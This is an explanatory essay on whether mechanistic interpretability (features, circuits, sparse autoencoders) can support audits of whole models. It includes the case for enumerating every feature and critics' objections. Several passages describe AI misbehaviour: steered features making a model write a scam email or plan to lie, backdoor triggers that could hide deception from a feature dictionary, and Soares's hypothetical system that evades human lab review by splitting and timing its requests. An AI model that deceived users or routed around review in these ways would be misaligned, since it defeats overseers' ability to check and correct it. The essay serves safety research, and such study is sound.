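# Whether understanding a neural network's separate circuits adds up to an audit of the whole model

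## Features, circuits and the question of whether explanations add up

Mechanistic interpretability examines the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps containing adjustable numbers. Engineers write the training procedure that adjusts these numbers, and the finished program can consist of billions of them, none written by hand or labeled. Researchers have nevertheless explained a fair number of small mechanisms, such as how a model copies a name from earlier in the text or adds two-digit numbers.

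Many interpretability researchers would like to use explanations of features and circuits to audit whole models for hidden or harmful behaviour. Ideally, auditors could sometimes conclude that a model will not do a particular dangerous thing. Such a conclusion covers everything in the network, whereas the explanations cover small pieces of it, and the pieces share numbers and interfere with one another. Whether the explanations can be combined into a claim about the whole network is an open question.

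*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's work as reverse engineering. Researchers break a network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the proposal. The paper's standard for "understanding" is that knowledge of the mechanisms should let people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

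### What is inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for each possible next token. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer then computes something from the current list and adds the result to it.

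A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The MLP multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the middle is a neuron. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

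The entries of the matrices are the weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called activations.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream after any layer equals the starting code plus everything the layers so far have written. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central to the field, since it lets researchers divide a computation into contributions from separate components. Adding to a single stream also means that all the components write into the same space, and every later component can read what an earlier one wrote.

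### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across a layer's activations. The more of this pattern the activations contain, the more strongly the feature is present. The textbook example uses the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender.

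The definition of a feature is less settled than the example suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activation predict the concept and that changing it change the related behaviour. They also point to representations that do not fit a single direction, so "features are directions" is best taken as an approximation that often holds.

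A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a well-known circuit with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Even very small transformers predict "Sally" next. One attention head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second "Aunt", a later head finds the position whose preceding token was also "Aunt" and copies the token there, "Sally". Researchers call this later head an induction head.

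Researchers check such an explanation by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. If zeroing the copying head makes "Sally" much less likely, the head matters to the prediction. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this doesn't show how it matters. They compare the problem to one in neuroscience, where briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to that region. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. So a part may contribute to a prediction even if ablating it has little effect, and a large effect doesn't show which computation the part performs.

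Finding features usually takes a second network. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Its training penalises both the error in the rewritten activations and the total size of the entries used. The second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any one input. For a word in a French recipe, the sum might contain a large amount of a "French" entry, a moderate amount of a "cooking" entry, and small amounts of a few others.

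A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict an MLP's output from its input, so that it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues trained a variant on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. Some of the transcoder's dictionary entries became active when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and pushed the output towards answers ending in 5.

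### Why a neuron can respond to several things

The easiest network to audit would have one feature per neuron. Real neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, though researchers now dispute how common such neurons are in language models. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads show the same mixing. This mixing can arise in two quite different ways.

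Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, f1 on the first neuron and f2 on the second. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees leaves one neuron holding about 0.7 × (f1 − f2) and the other about 0.7 × (f1 + f2), so each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, and anyone who knows the angle of rotation can undo it and read each feature exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that polysemantic neurons can result from the choice of axes alone.

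In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it, which is called interference.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but a rotated code can produce them too, so finding them does not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. With a rotated code, an auditor only has to find the right axes to separate the parts cleanly. With superposition, some interference remains even if the auditor knows every direction perfectly.

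### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case of superposition, two features, each either off (0) or on (1), are stored in a single number, h = f1 − f2. The network reads f1 back with ReLU(h) and f2 with ReLU(−h).

| f1 | f2 | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both missed |

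When at most one feature is on, the readout is perfect. When both are on, they cancel and h is zero, which is also its value when neither is on, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases from h.

The harm from these collisions depends on how often they happen. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, they collide once in 10,000 inputs. Shi and colleagues measure the readout's quality by the share of a feature's variance it recovers. They calculate that when each feature is on a fraction p of the time, the ReLU readout recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. That is about 99% at p = 0.01, and it approaches 100% as the features grow rarer.

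A linear readout can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant. It recovers at most half, however rare the features are, because f1 and f2 contribute equally to the variation in h and rescaling h cannot separate them. An auditor who tested for f1 with only a linear probe would therefore underestimate how well the layer stores it.

Sharing the dimension gives a lower error than reserving it for one feature whenever p is below one half. A layer that used its one dimension for f1 and always guessed "off" for f2 would have an average squared error of p, or 0.01. The shared code's error, summed over both features, is 2p², or 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller.

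These figures are averages, and they assume that the features occur independently. If the two features tend to occur together, collisions are more frequent. Someone who chooses the inputs can make the readout fail every time.

### The toy-model experiments

It was unclear whether ordinary training would produce such a code until Elhage and colleagues tested it on networks small enough to inspect completely. They made up lists of features, each zero most of the time, and trained a network to compress a list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through a ReLU. The training error weighted some features more heavily than others. Because the researchers had made up the features, they could see exactly where the network represented each one.

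When five features were always active, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it packed in more of them. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, settled into a regular pentagon. A purely linear network never packed in more features than it had dimensions, because without the ReLU it could not filter out the interference. With two features and one dimension, the network kept only the first feature, kept only the second, or used the code h = f1 − f2 to represent both. It switched abruptly between these solutions as the researchers varied the features' rarity and importance.

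Storage is the lesser part of what a network does, so the team also tried computation. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, since the absolute value of x equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and 40 neurons would then be enough for 20 features. Once the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, with individual neurons serving several at a time. (Later theory has put limits on how far this can go.)

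In one pattern found in these networks, two neurons work together, and an accurate description of either one alone would give the wrong prediction for the network. One neuron might take in a first feature with weight 2 and a second with weight −½, and pass its value on to the two corresponding outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the first feature has the value 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it sends the correct value, 1, to the first output and a spurious 4 to the second. The other neuron strongly suppresses the second output in this situation, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative value into zero.

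Interference also made the networks easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues computed small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, at most a tenth of its usual size. The damage from these changes more than tripled as superposition set in. A network can thus have a low average error and a much larger worst-case error. The team thought superposition itself would probably carry over to real models, along with the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but they were much less sure about the pentagons and other geometry.

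### Local explanation, global explanation, guarantee

In the same toy networks, features that tended to occur together were often represented at right angles to each other. A researcher who studies a narrow enough kind of input may therefore find hardly any interference and understand the network well. Elhage and colleagues warned against basing safety claims on this kind of understanding, because such claims need explanations that hold for everything the model encounters in training and outside it. They hoped a complete list of features would make that possible. Three achievements are easy to confuse here, and most of the disagreement over auditing is about how much they differ.

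A local explanation accounts for what the network does on one input or one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues explained in detail how a model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". They replaced the model's MLPs with their transcoder and drew a graph of how the transcoder's features influenced one another. In the graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leads to features that promote its first letter, and these feed into a feature that promotes "DAG".

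The researchers held the attention patterns fixed and added correction terms for whatever the transcoder had missed, so that the arithmetic matched the original model exactly on this prompt. They compare the result to approximating a curve near one point, which works close to that point but becomes inaccurate further away. They describe their graphs as "locally valid" and name global validity as the goal.

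Even on the prompt the substitute was built for, a matching output is weak evidence, since the substitute could reach the same answer by another route. The team therefore perturbed features in the original model and checked that the effects agreed with the graph. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, drew similar graphs for their own method and judged them incomplete as explanations, because they trace how much one part influences another but not how influences combine where the network is nonlinear.

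A global explanation holds across all the inputs of interest. Sharkey and colleagues contrast explaining why a model made one particular decision with explaining how it solves a general class of problems. Moving from the first to the second first requires specifying which inputs are of interest. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a simple model as a global explanation of a network only relative to a named region of inputs, on which it must approximate the network well. An explanation of mechanisms has to meet a harder condition than this definition, which concerns outputs.

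Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately absurd example to show why short, accurate explanations of a network's behavior on individual inputs may not add up to an explanation of the whole network. Suppose someone invents a separate component for every training input, which gives the right output on that input and is declared irrelevant to all others. Each explanation would be short and would reproduce the output perfectly, but together they would form a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works or predict its output on a new input.

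A requirement on the components that an explanation treats as irrelevant rules this out. Removing any combination of them must leave the output unchanged. Suppose the components in set S1 explain input x1 and those in set S2 explain input x2. A network built from both sets must then give approximately the right output on both inputs. The two explanations can therefore merge into one that covers x1 and x2, and this merging can continue over more of the data. The lookup table fails this requirement because its made-up components interfere with one another when present together.

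Interference makes the demand hard to meet in practice. Ameisen and colleagues encountered it when they looked for connections that hold on every prompt. Features that never occur together can have large weights between them, even though these weights don't affect what the model does with ordinary text. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how strict the demand should be. If it is too loose, the explanations can no longer be merged. If it is fully strict, an adversary who picks the worst combination of removals can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, so even good explanations fail.

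A guarantee is a claim about all inputs in a stated set, with a proof or a bound on the error. The shared dimension h = f1 − f2 illustrates how this differs from local and global explanations. Tracing the calculation for one input with f1 on and f2 off gives a correct local explanation. Describing the code and how often each feature occurs gives a global one, that the readout is right on 9,999 inputs in 10,000. The claim "the readout is exact on every input where at most one feature is on" is a guarantee, and the first three rows of the table prove it. To rely on it, someone must also show that the model will never receive an input with both features on. An average success rate cannot establish this, and the one input in 10,000 where the readout fails may be the one an auditor cares about.

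A proof about a real network has to cover more than one about the toy case, where the feature directions are known and fully account for the activations. In a language model the directions are estimates, and the dictionary fails to reproduce part of the activations, so a guarantee would also need a bound on what that missing part can do. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks some capability, and giving assurances about inputs that testers haven't tried, among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. They also report a clear gap between current explanations and guarantees of that kind. An audit without such a guarantee may well find a harmful mechanism. If it finds nothing, the auditors still have to say how much of the model, and which inputs, their search could have missed.

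## The case for listing every feature in a model

An auditor with a complete list of a model's features would not have to guess which ones the search had missed. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues argued that such a list was the most promising way they could see to show that a network won't do certain harmful things. Researchers now call this approach enumerative safety.

The plan addresses a problem that testing cannot solve. Olah (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that people working on safety want to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Claims in machine learning are normally about averages over a known range of inputs, but "never" covers every input, including ones unlike any the testers tried. Olah thought the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures counted, but did not know how to define them.

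An auditor can't try every input to a network or inspect every state it could be in. A layer of 512 neurons, each either on or off, has about 10^154 possible states. If all of those states are combinations of a few thousand features, and people can understand each feature separately, the auditor has a few thousand things to examine. Olah described a complete set of features as "a hook to enumerate over", which would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour.

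### The argument in steps

Neither text sets the argument out formally, but its premises are roughly these:

1. Circuits produce a network's behaviour, and circuits consist of features joined by weights.
2. People can understand each feature on its own, without going through every combination of features.
3. Once researchers know the features at both ends of a weight, they can interpret the weight, and so work out which circuits the features form.
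4. A harmful behaviour such as deliberate deception needs a circuit of a recognisable kind.
5. With a complete list of features, an auditor can check everywhere such a circuit could be. If the auditor finds none, the network contains none.

Elhage and colleagues want a list of every feature because they need a statement about all the features to show that a circuit does not exist, whereas a partial list is enough to show that one does. They claimed only that being able to make such statements would be a significant step towards ruling circuits out.

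This is also why they distrusted accounts that hold only on narrow data. A list made by studying a model on cooking recipes will miss any feature that becomes active only when the model writes code, along with every circuit that depends on it.

A full list might also reveal problems that nobody had thought of, since the auditor wouldn't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Searching for something specific can mislead. Olah gives the example of an image classifier in which one layer detects dog heads and the layer before it detects snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe trained to find dog heads will also succeed on the earlier layer, because those features together predict a dog head very well, even though that layer may have no dog-head feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar mistake with a network trained on the board game Othello.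 Researchers first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the network represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### A model that knows what deception is

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues rejected the simplest use of the list, which would be to look for a "deception" feature and declare the model safe if there isn't one. A model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. Without some representation of deception, for instance, it could hardly summarise a spy novel or warn a user about a fraudulent email.

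They suggested a subtler claim, that none of the deception features take part in certain specified circuits. For example, an auditor might try to show that these features affect how the model describes characters in a story but not how it reports its own actions. (This example is illustrative; the footnote refers only to "circuits X, Y and Z".) This makes the audit considerably larger, because the auditor needs to know the connections between features as well as the features themselves, and which circuits matter.

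### Why listing features means undoing superposition

If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features. If the features instead lay along other directions, all at right angles to each other, researchers could still find them one by one, removing each from the activations before looking for the next. But when directions overlap, removing one feature also removes part of the features it overlaps with.

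Conversely, someone who knows all the feature directions can usually work out which features are active, even though there are more features than dimensions. For example, the toy network that stored five features in two dimensions arranged them as a pentagon. Two numbers normally can't determine five unknowns, but if only one feature is active, the activations lie on the line from the pentagon's center to one of its corners, and that corner identifies the feature. If two features are active at once, more than one pair may fit. Recovering many quantities from few measurements by assuming that most of them are zero is called compressed sensing.

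A researcher who knows the features' directions can "unfold" the activations into those of a larger imaginary network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and solving superposition as the same problem. They saw three ways to approach it.

#### Train models without superposition

In the small networks studied in "Toy Models of Superposition", adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations easily removed superposition but increased the error. The team expected the increase to be large in a language model, which learns about many rare things. Language models had learned about some of the team's own members, for example, though their names presumably made up far less than one in a million tokens. A network that gave each such feature its own neuron would have to be much bigger. The team hoped to offset some of the extra computation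 with designs that run only part of the network on each input.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. By October 2023 the team had given up on building models without superposition because of this result, not because of the cost.

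A small calculation shows why. Suppose four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty for assigning a low probability to the right token, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. This is a third source of polysemantic neurons, besides rotated axes and superposition. (Other researchers have since revived the first route with models whose weights, instead of their activations, are sparse.)

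#### Find the directions afterwards

The second route leaves the model alone and searches its activations for feature directions, so it cannot harm performance. But finding the features is harder, because nobody knows in advance how many to look for and the model was not trained to keep interference between them low. The scale is another obstacle. Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of activations for millions of neurons and billions of tokens, which researchers would have to rewrite in terms of perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons.

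#### Combine the two

A model with somewhat less superposition might be easier to decode after training. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction should barely raise the loss, because training settles near the amount of superposition that minimizes it, and small changes near a minimum have little effect.

### What dictionary learning delivered

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic took the second route, using sparse autoencoders. They deliberately chose a fairly weak method because a very powerful decoder might recover features that the network itself cannot use. Exact compressed sensing can require an impractical amount of computation, which the network certainly isn't performing. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features.

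"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations, and found entries for features such as Arabic script and DNA sequences.

Larger dictionaries contained finer distinctions. The smallest had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 entries had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing readable text. The plan depends on discovering distinctions like this one, which was harmless but which nobody had thought to look for.

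To estimate how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the team replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's version of them and measured how much worse the model predicted text. With 4,096 entries, the loss in accuracy was 21% of the loss from switching the MLP off, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. The team advised taking both figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected many more features, each accounting for less than the last.

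It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. They decomposed the residual stream at a single point halfway through the network. About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries were never active on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million in use.

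Many of these features were general. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error but ignored spelling mistakes in English prose. The team also found features related to backdoors in code, flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

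The researchers tested what the features did by holding them at artificial values while the model ran. When they held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Raising the scam feature made it write a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write, and raising the secrecy feature made it plan to lie to the user.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to forget a word. The model said it would, which was untrue because a transformer can't delete a word from the text it has been given. Just before the answer, a feature associated with internal conflict was active. When the researchers raised the feature's activation to twice its maximum, the model repeated the word and explained that it could not really forget it. The researchers note that they might never have predicted that this feature was involved.

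Such experiments show that a feature can drive a behaviour, but not that it does so at its ordinary strength. The authors did not claim that any of the features were yet useful for safety. They were not surprised that the features exist, given how many stories of betrayal and killer robots appear in a model's training data.

For several features, the team confirmed that the concept was present in the text when the feature was strongly active. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature becomes active whenever the concept is present. This gap matters for enumeration because an auditor who wants to treat an inactive deception feature as evidence of honesty needs to know that the feature becomes active whenever deception is present.

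### How much was missing

The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements usually did not. A concept had an even chance of being included when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries in the dictionary. If that pattern holds, finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live entries.

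A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. But an auditor looking for a rare mechanism would then have to recognise it from a combination of ordinary features, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, the 12 million live entries in Sonnet's largest dictionary were at most a little over 1% of the total.

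The length of a complete feature list is also a problem. Bricken and colleagues expected that even after a perfect solution to superposition, researchers would still have to turn millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, as the entries in a large database do, so that people could understand many at once. The alternative is to have AI systems read the list, but auditors would then need a reason to trust those systems.

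### From "never" to a brain scan

Amodei described Anthropic's long-run aim as something like a brain scan for models. It would be very likely to find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. The company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool would exist within five to ten years, but feared that powerful AI would arrive first.

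This is a weaker aim than Olah's. A scan that finds most problems with high probability can be extremely useful, but it doesn't show that a model will never lie. Amodei also wanted developers to keep the scan separate from training. If a developer trained a model to look good on the scan, a good result would no longer be independent evidence.

### What the argument needs

For a list of features to support the stronger claim, that a dangerous circuit is absent, all of the following have to be true:

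- The model's behaviour comes from features and the connections between them, and whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce cannot produce the dangerous behaviour.
- There is a definite set of features to find, or at least the conclusion doesn't depend on how finely a dictionary divides them.
- The search finds the rare features as well as the common ones, and the auditors can tell when the list is complete.
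- The description of each feature is right about both when it becomes active and what it then does, including on inputs unlike those used to find it.
- Researchers can trace the circuits through the whole network, and interference between features does not add effects that the circuits leave out.
- Auditors can say what a dangerous circuit would look like, even though a harmless model also has to represent deception.
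- People, or AI systems that they have reason to trust, can get through the whole list.

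## The case that a list of parts does not describe the whole

Several critics argue that an audit based on a list of a model's parts could miss a dangerous behaviour, even if the list included every direction researchers could find and labelled each one correctly. The behaviour might not correspond to any entry, or it might arise only when harmless parts interact. Lewis Smith, who wrote one of the fullest versions of this argument, was himself an interpretability researcher, working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind at the time.

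### Does everything a model knows have a direction?

Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that directions represent some or many of the things a network uses. The strong claim is that directions represent all or nearly all of them. Finding millions of directions is good evidence for the weak claim but poor evidence for the strong one, because a search for directions can't find anything else.

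Listing features works as a route to safety only if the strong claim is true and each direction has a single meaning that people can grasp without studying the rest of the network. A network could meet the first condition but not the second.

Smith gives the example of a loop counter. Suppose a program adds up a list of prices and uses one variable to track how many it has added. Anyone who reads the code understands the variable at once. But researchers often label a dictionary entry by collecting the texts on which it is most active. If they did this for the counter, they might find grocery bills, hotel invoices and phone contracts, with no topic in common. Smith argues that nothing rules out such counters in a language model unless transformers are limited to very shallow computations, but he doesn't report finding any.

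A dictionary can also be too large. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colour (red, blue, green) and three for shape (circle, triangle, square). These six directions would describe everything the network does with the shapes, but a larger dictionary might instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle".

The usual training penalty can be lower for nine colour-shape combinations than for six separate colours and shapes. Suppose the six directions have length 1 and each colour is at right angles to each shape. Describing a red circle as "red" plus "circle" takes two entries of size 1, for a total of 2. A single "red circle" entry lies on the diagonal between them and needs a size of √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has a penalty about 30% lower.

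The nine-entry dictionary could mislead an auditor. If its training data included no blue triangles, it would have eight entries and none for a blue triangle, even though the network could represent one by combining "blue" and "triangle". Making the dictionary larger doesn't fix this problem. Smith notes that a large enough dictionary could hold one entry for every data point, which would make it a lookup table. He therefore doubts that the "orders of magnitude" more features that Anthropic's researchers expected to find would all be real parts of the model.

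A dictionary entry can have the wrong label even when it corresponds to a real part of the network. Smith argues, adapting a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary. He had studied the circuit that small language models called Pythia use to handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Several dictionary entries in that circuit carried information about whether a noun was singular or plural. Judging by the texts that activated them most, the same entries seemed to represent something more specific.

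Someone who favors listing the parts can answer that labels need not rest on texts alone. Templeton and colleagues also changed features and watched what the model did, and auditors could record those effects for every feature on the list. This would improve the labels but give up some of the appeal of studying each feature on its own.

### Knowledge without an entry

Smith's other objection would apply even to a perfect dictionary. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A spreadsheet represents a number explicitly because a particular cell stands for that number. A system represents something tacitly if it reliably behaves in the right way even though no part of it stands for that thing.

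Someone deciding on a legal chess move probably pictures the board. But the picture doesn't choose the move, so something still has to work out which moves are legal. If that step consulted another representation, a further step would have to interpret it, and so on. At some point the system must act correctly without consulting another representation. A network may have circuits that together move knights properly, without having a direction that represents the rule about knights.

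Smith extends this to reasons and goals. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If it chooses move A over move B because a very deep search gave A better results, there may be no component that shows the reason. Some variable must record the chosen move, but that variable doesn't explain the choice. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside it represents that aim. A model might also act as if it had a goal without containing a direction that represents the goal.

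Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and offers AlphaZero only as proof that tacit knowledge exists. No one knows how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

The best reply is that people who want to list a network's parts never meant to list only its features. A rule without a direction of its own still has to come from the weights that connect features, and a complete map of the circuits would include those weights and therefore the rule. But the auditor would have to recognise the rule from many small connections, none of them labelled with its name. The list of features was supposed to show the auditor where to look, and it has no entry for a rule like this.

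Smith thinks a search for explicit representations may work perfectly well for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but he doubts that a catalogue of features supports strong claims about the whole system. He also points out that if the strong claim were true, large enough dictionaries should settle on one fixed set of features, and he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

### Danger in behaviours rather than features

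Smith asks whether the list can be complete, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, questions how an auditor would use it even if it were. His *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) calls enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because features are not dangerous or safe in themselves. If part of a network responds to guns, the system may be dangerous, or it may just recognise a dangerous object. Similarly, knowing which atoms a substance contains is a poor guide to whether it is poisonous.

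Segerie worries most about high-level abilities such as hacking, flattering users, or knowing when and where the system is running. That knowledge might consist of features for the date, the location and the user's needs. Each feature is harmless on its own, and removing them would make the model less useful. Some harmful behaviour may not be inside the network, because a model that has learned to look up a recipe and follow it can do whatever the recipe describes.

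The gun example is a good argument against looking for features with alarming names, but Elhage and colleagues had already rejected that approach in favour of checking which circuits such features are part of. Segerie dismisses Olah's version of this proposal as the same plan restated in terms of circuits. That dismissal goes too far, because a gun feature that helps a model caption photographs has different connections from one that helps it aim a weapon, and a map of the circuits would show the difference.

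Hacking is a harder case for people who want to audit a model by listing its circuits, because a model that finds security holes so that a company can fix them may use the same circuits as one that finds them to break in. In a public debate with Segerie, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability* (2023), Lucius Bushnaq defended the reverse engineering of networks but conceded much of this point. He didn't expect to find a "lying component". He thought a model might have components for predicting and dealing with people, and that it could use them to lie, among other things. He hoped researchers would learn what a goal looks like inside a network, so that they could check what a model was using its abilities for.

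Segerie has since taken back part of his criticism. After "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, he added a note to the debate saying that the paper had changed his mind a little. Later, after researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, he wrote that he had been too confident and that enumerating features might be a workable end point for interpretability.

Segerie kept one objection that matters for audits. Suppose a developer trains a model to behave well until it sees a secret trigger phrase, and researchers then build a dictionary of features from text without the phrase. Segerie expects the dictionary to contain no deception feature, because the mechanism would never have been active. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but Elhage and colleagues saw the same gap in lists made from narrow data.

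Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's whole way of arguing. He commented on Segerie's critique that breakthroughs make things possible that people could hardly imagine beforehand, so it is a mistake to judge new science by the uses people can already describe. This is a fair defence of doing the research, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a feature list is good enough to certify a model today.

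Dmitry Vaintrob gave a more specific answer in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He agrees that understanding a model completely, down to its neurons, is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that auditors may not need that much detail. An engineer can treat a bridge as rods and joints to work out whether it will stand. The arrangement of atoms in the steel affects the answer only through a few large-scale quantities, such as strain and heat.

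Vaintrob suggests that language models may have levels of this kind. Induction heads would be near the bottom, and grammatical parsing, the representation of a chess position and deception would be higher up. If only a handful of high-level behaviours are active for any one token, a tool could check each token for deception with little compute, without a list of everything at the lower levels.

He offers this as a "plausible myth", to show that the critics haven't ruled out success, and doesn't give any of his scenarios more than a 50% chance. He adds that the separation between levels may be hard to prove, but that a safety method resting on unproven assumptions is still a success if it works. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a safer model, but an auditor claiming that a behaviour is absent would have to show that nothing at the lower levels can produce it.

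### Deception from harmless steps

Vaintrob's proposal assumes that deception would be recognisable as a behaviour at some level of the model. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had earlier described how it might not be, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). His subject was training models to be honest, but his central argument was about how the parts of a mind combine.

Soares imagines an AI system that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has learned to cut off any line of thought that starts to look deceptive. The staff take time to read long instructions carefully before acting on them. The system can't think about this review, because thoughts about the review could lead to thoughts about avoiding it. It finds only that longer instructions bring longer delays, and it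 estimates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

The system treats the delays as an ordinary technical problem. It finds that they depend on how long and how unusual the instructions are, and perhaps on who is working that day. Its reasoning then keeps breaking off, as it was trained to do. Another part of the system treats the interruptions as a fault and tries a method that has solved other problems. It restates the problem as an abstract graph, which includes the staff and how carefully each of them checks instructions, and searches for a path to the goal. The path it finds is to send a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a particular weekday.

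The system has now found a way around human review, although no single step was deceptive. The learned block on deceptive thoughts had never applied to graphs, and extending it to them might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or plan routes through a network.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect any real system to think this way. He claims more generally that intelligence largely consists of combining methods in new ways. If deceiving people would help a system reach its goals, some new combination of methods may eventually exploit that.

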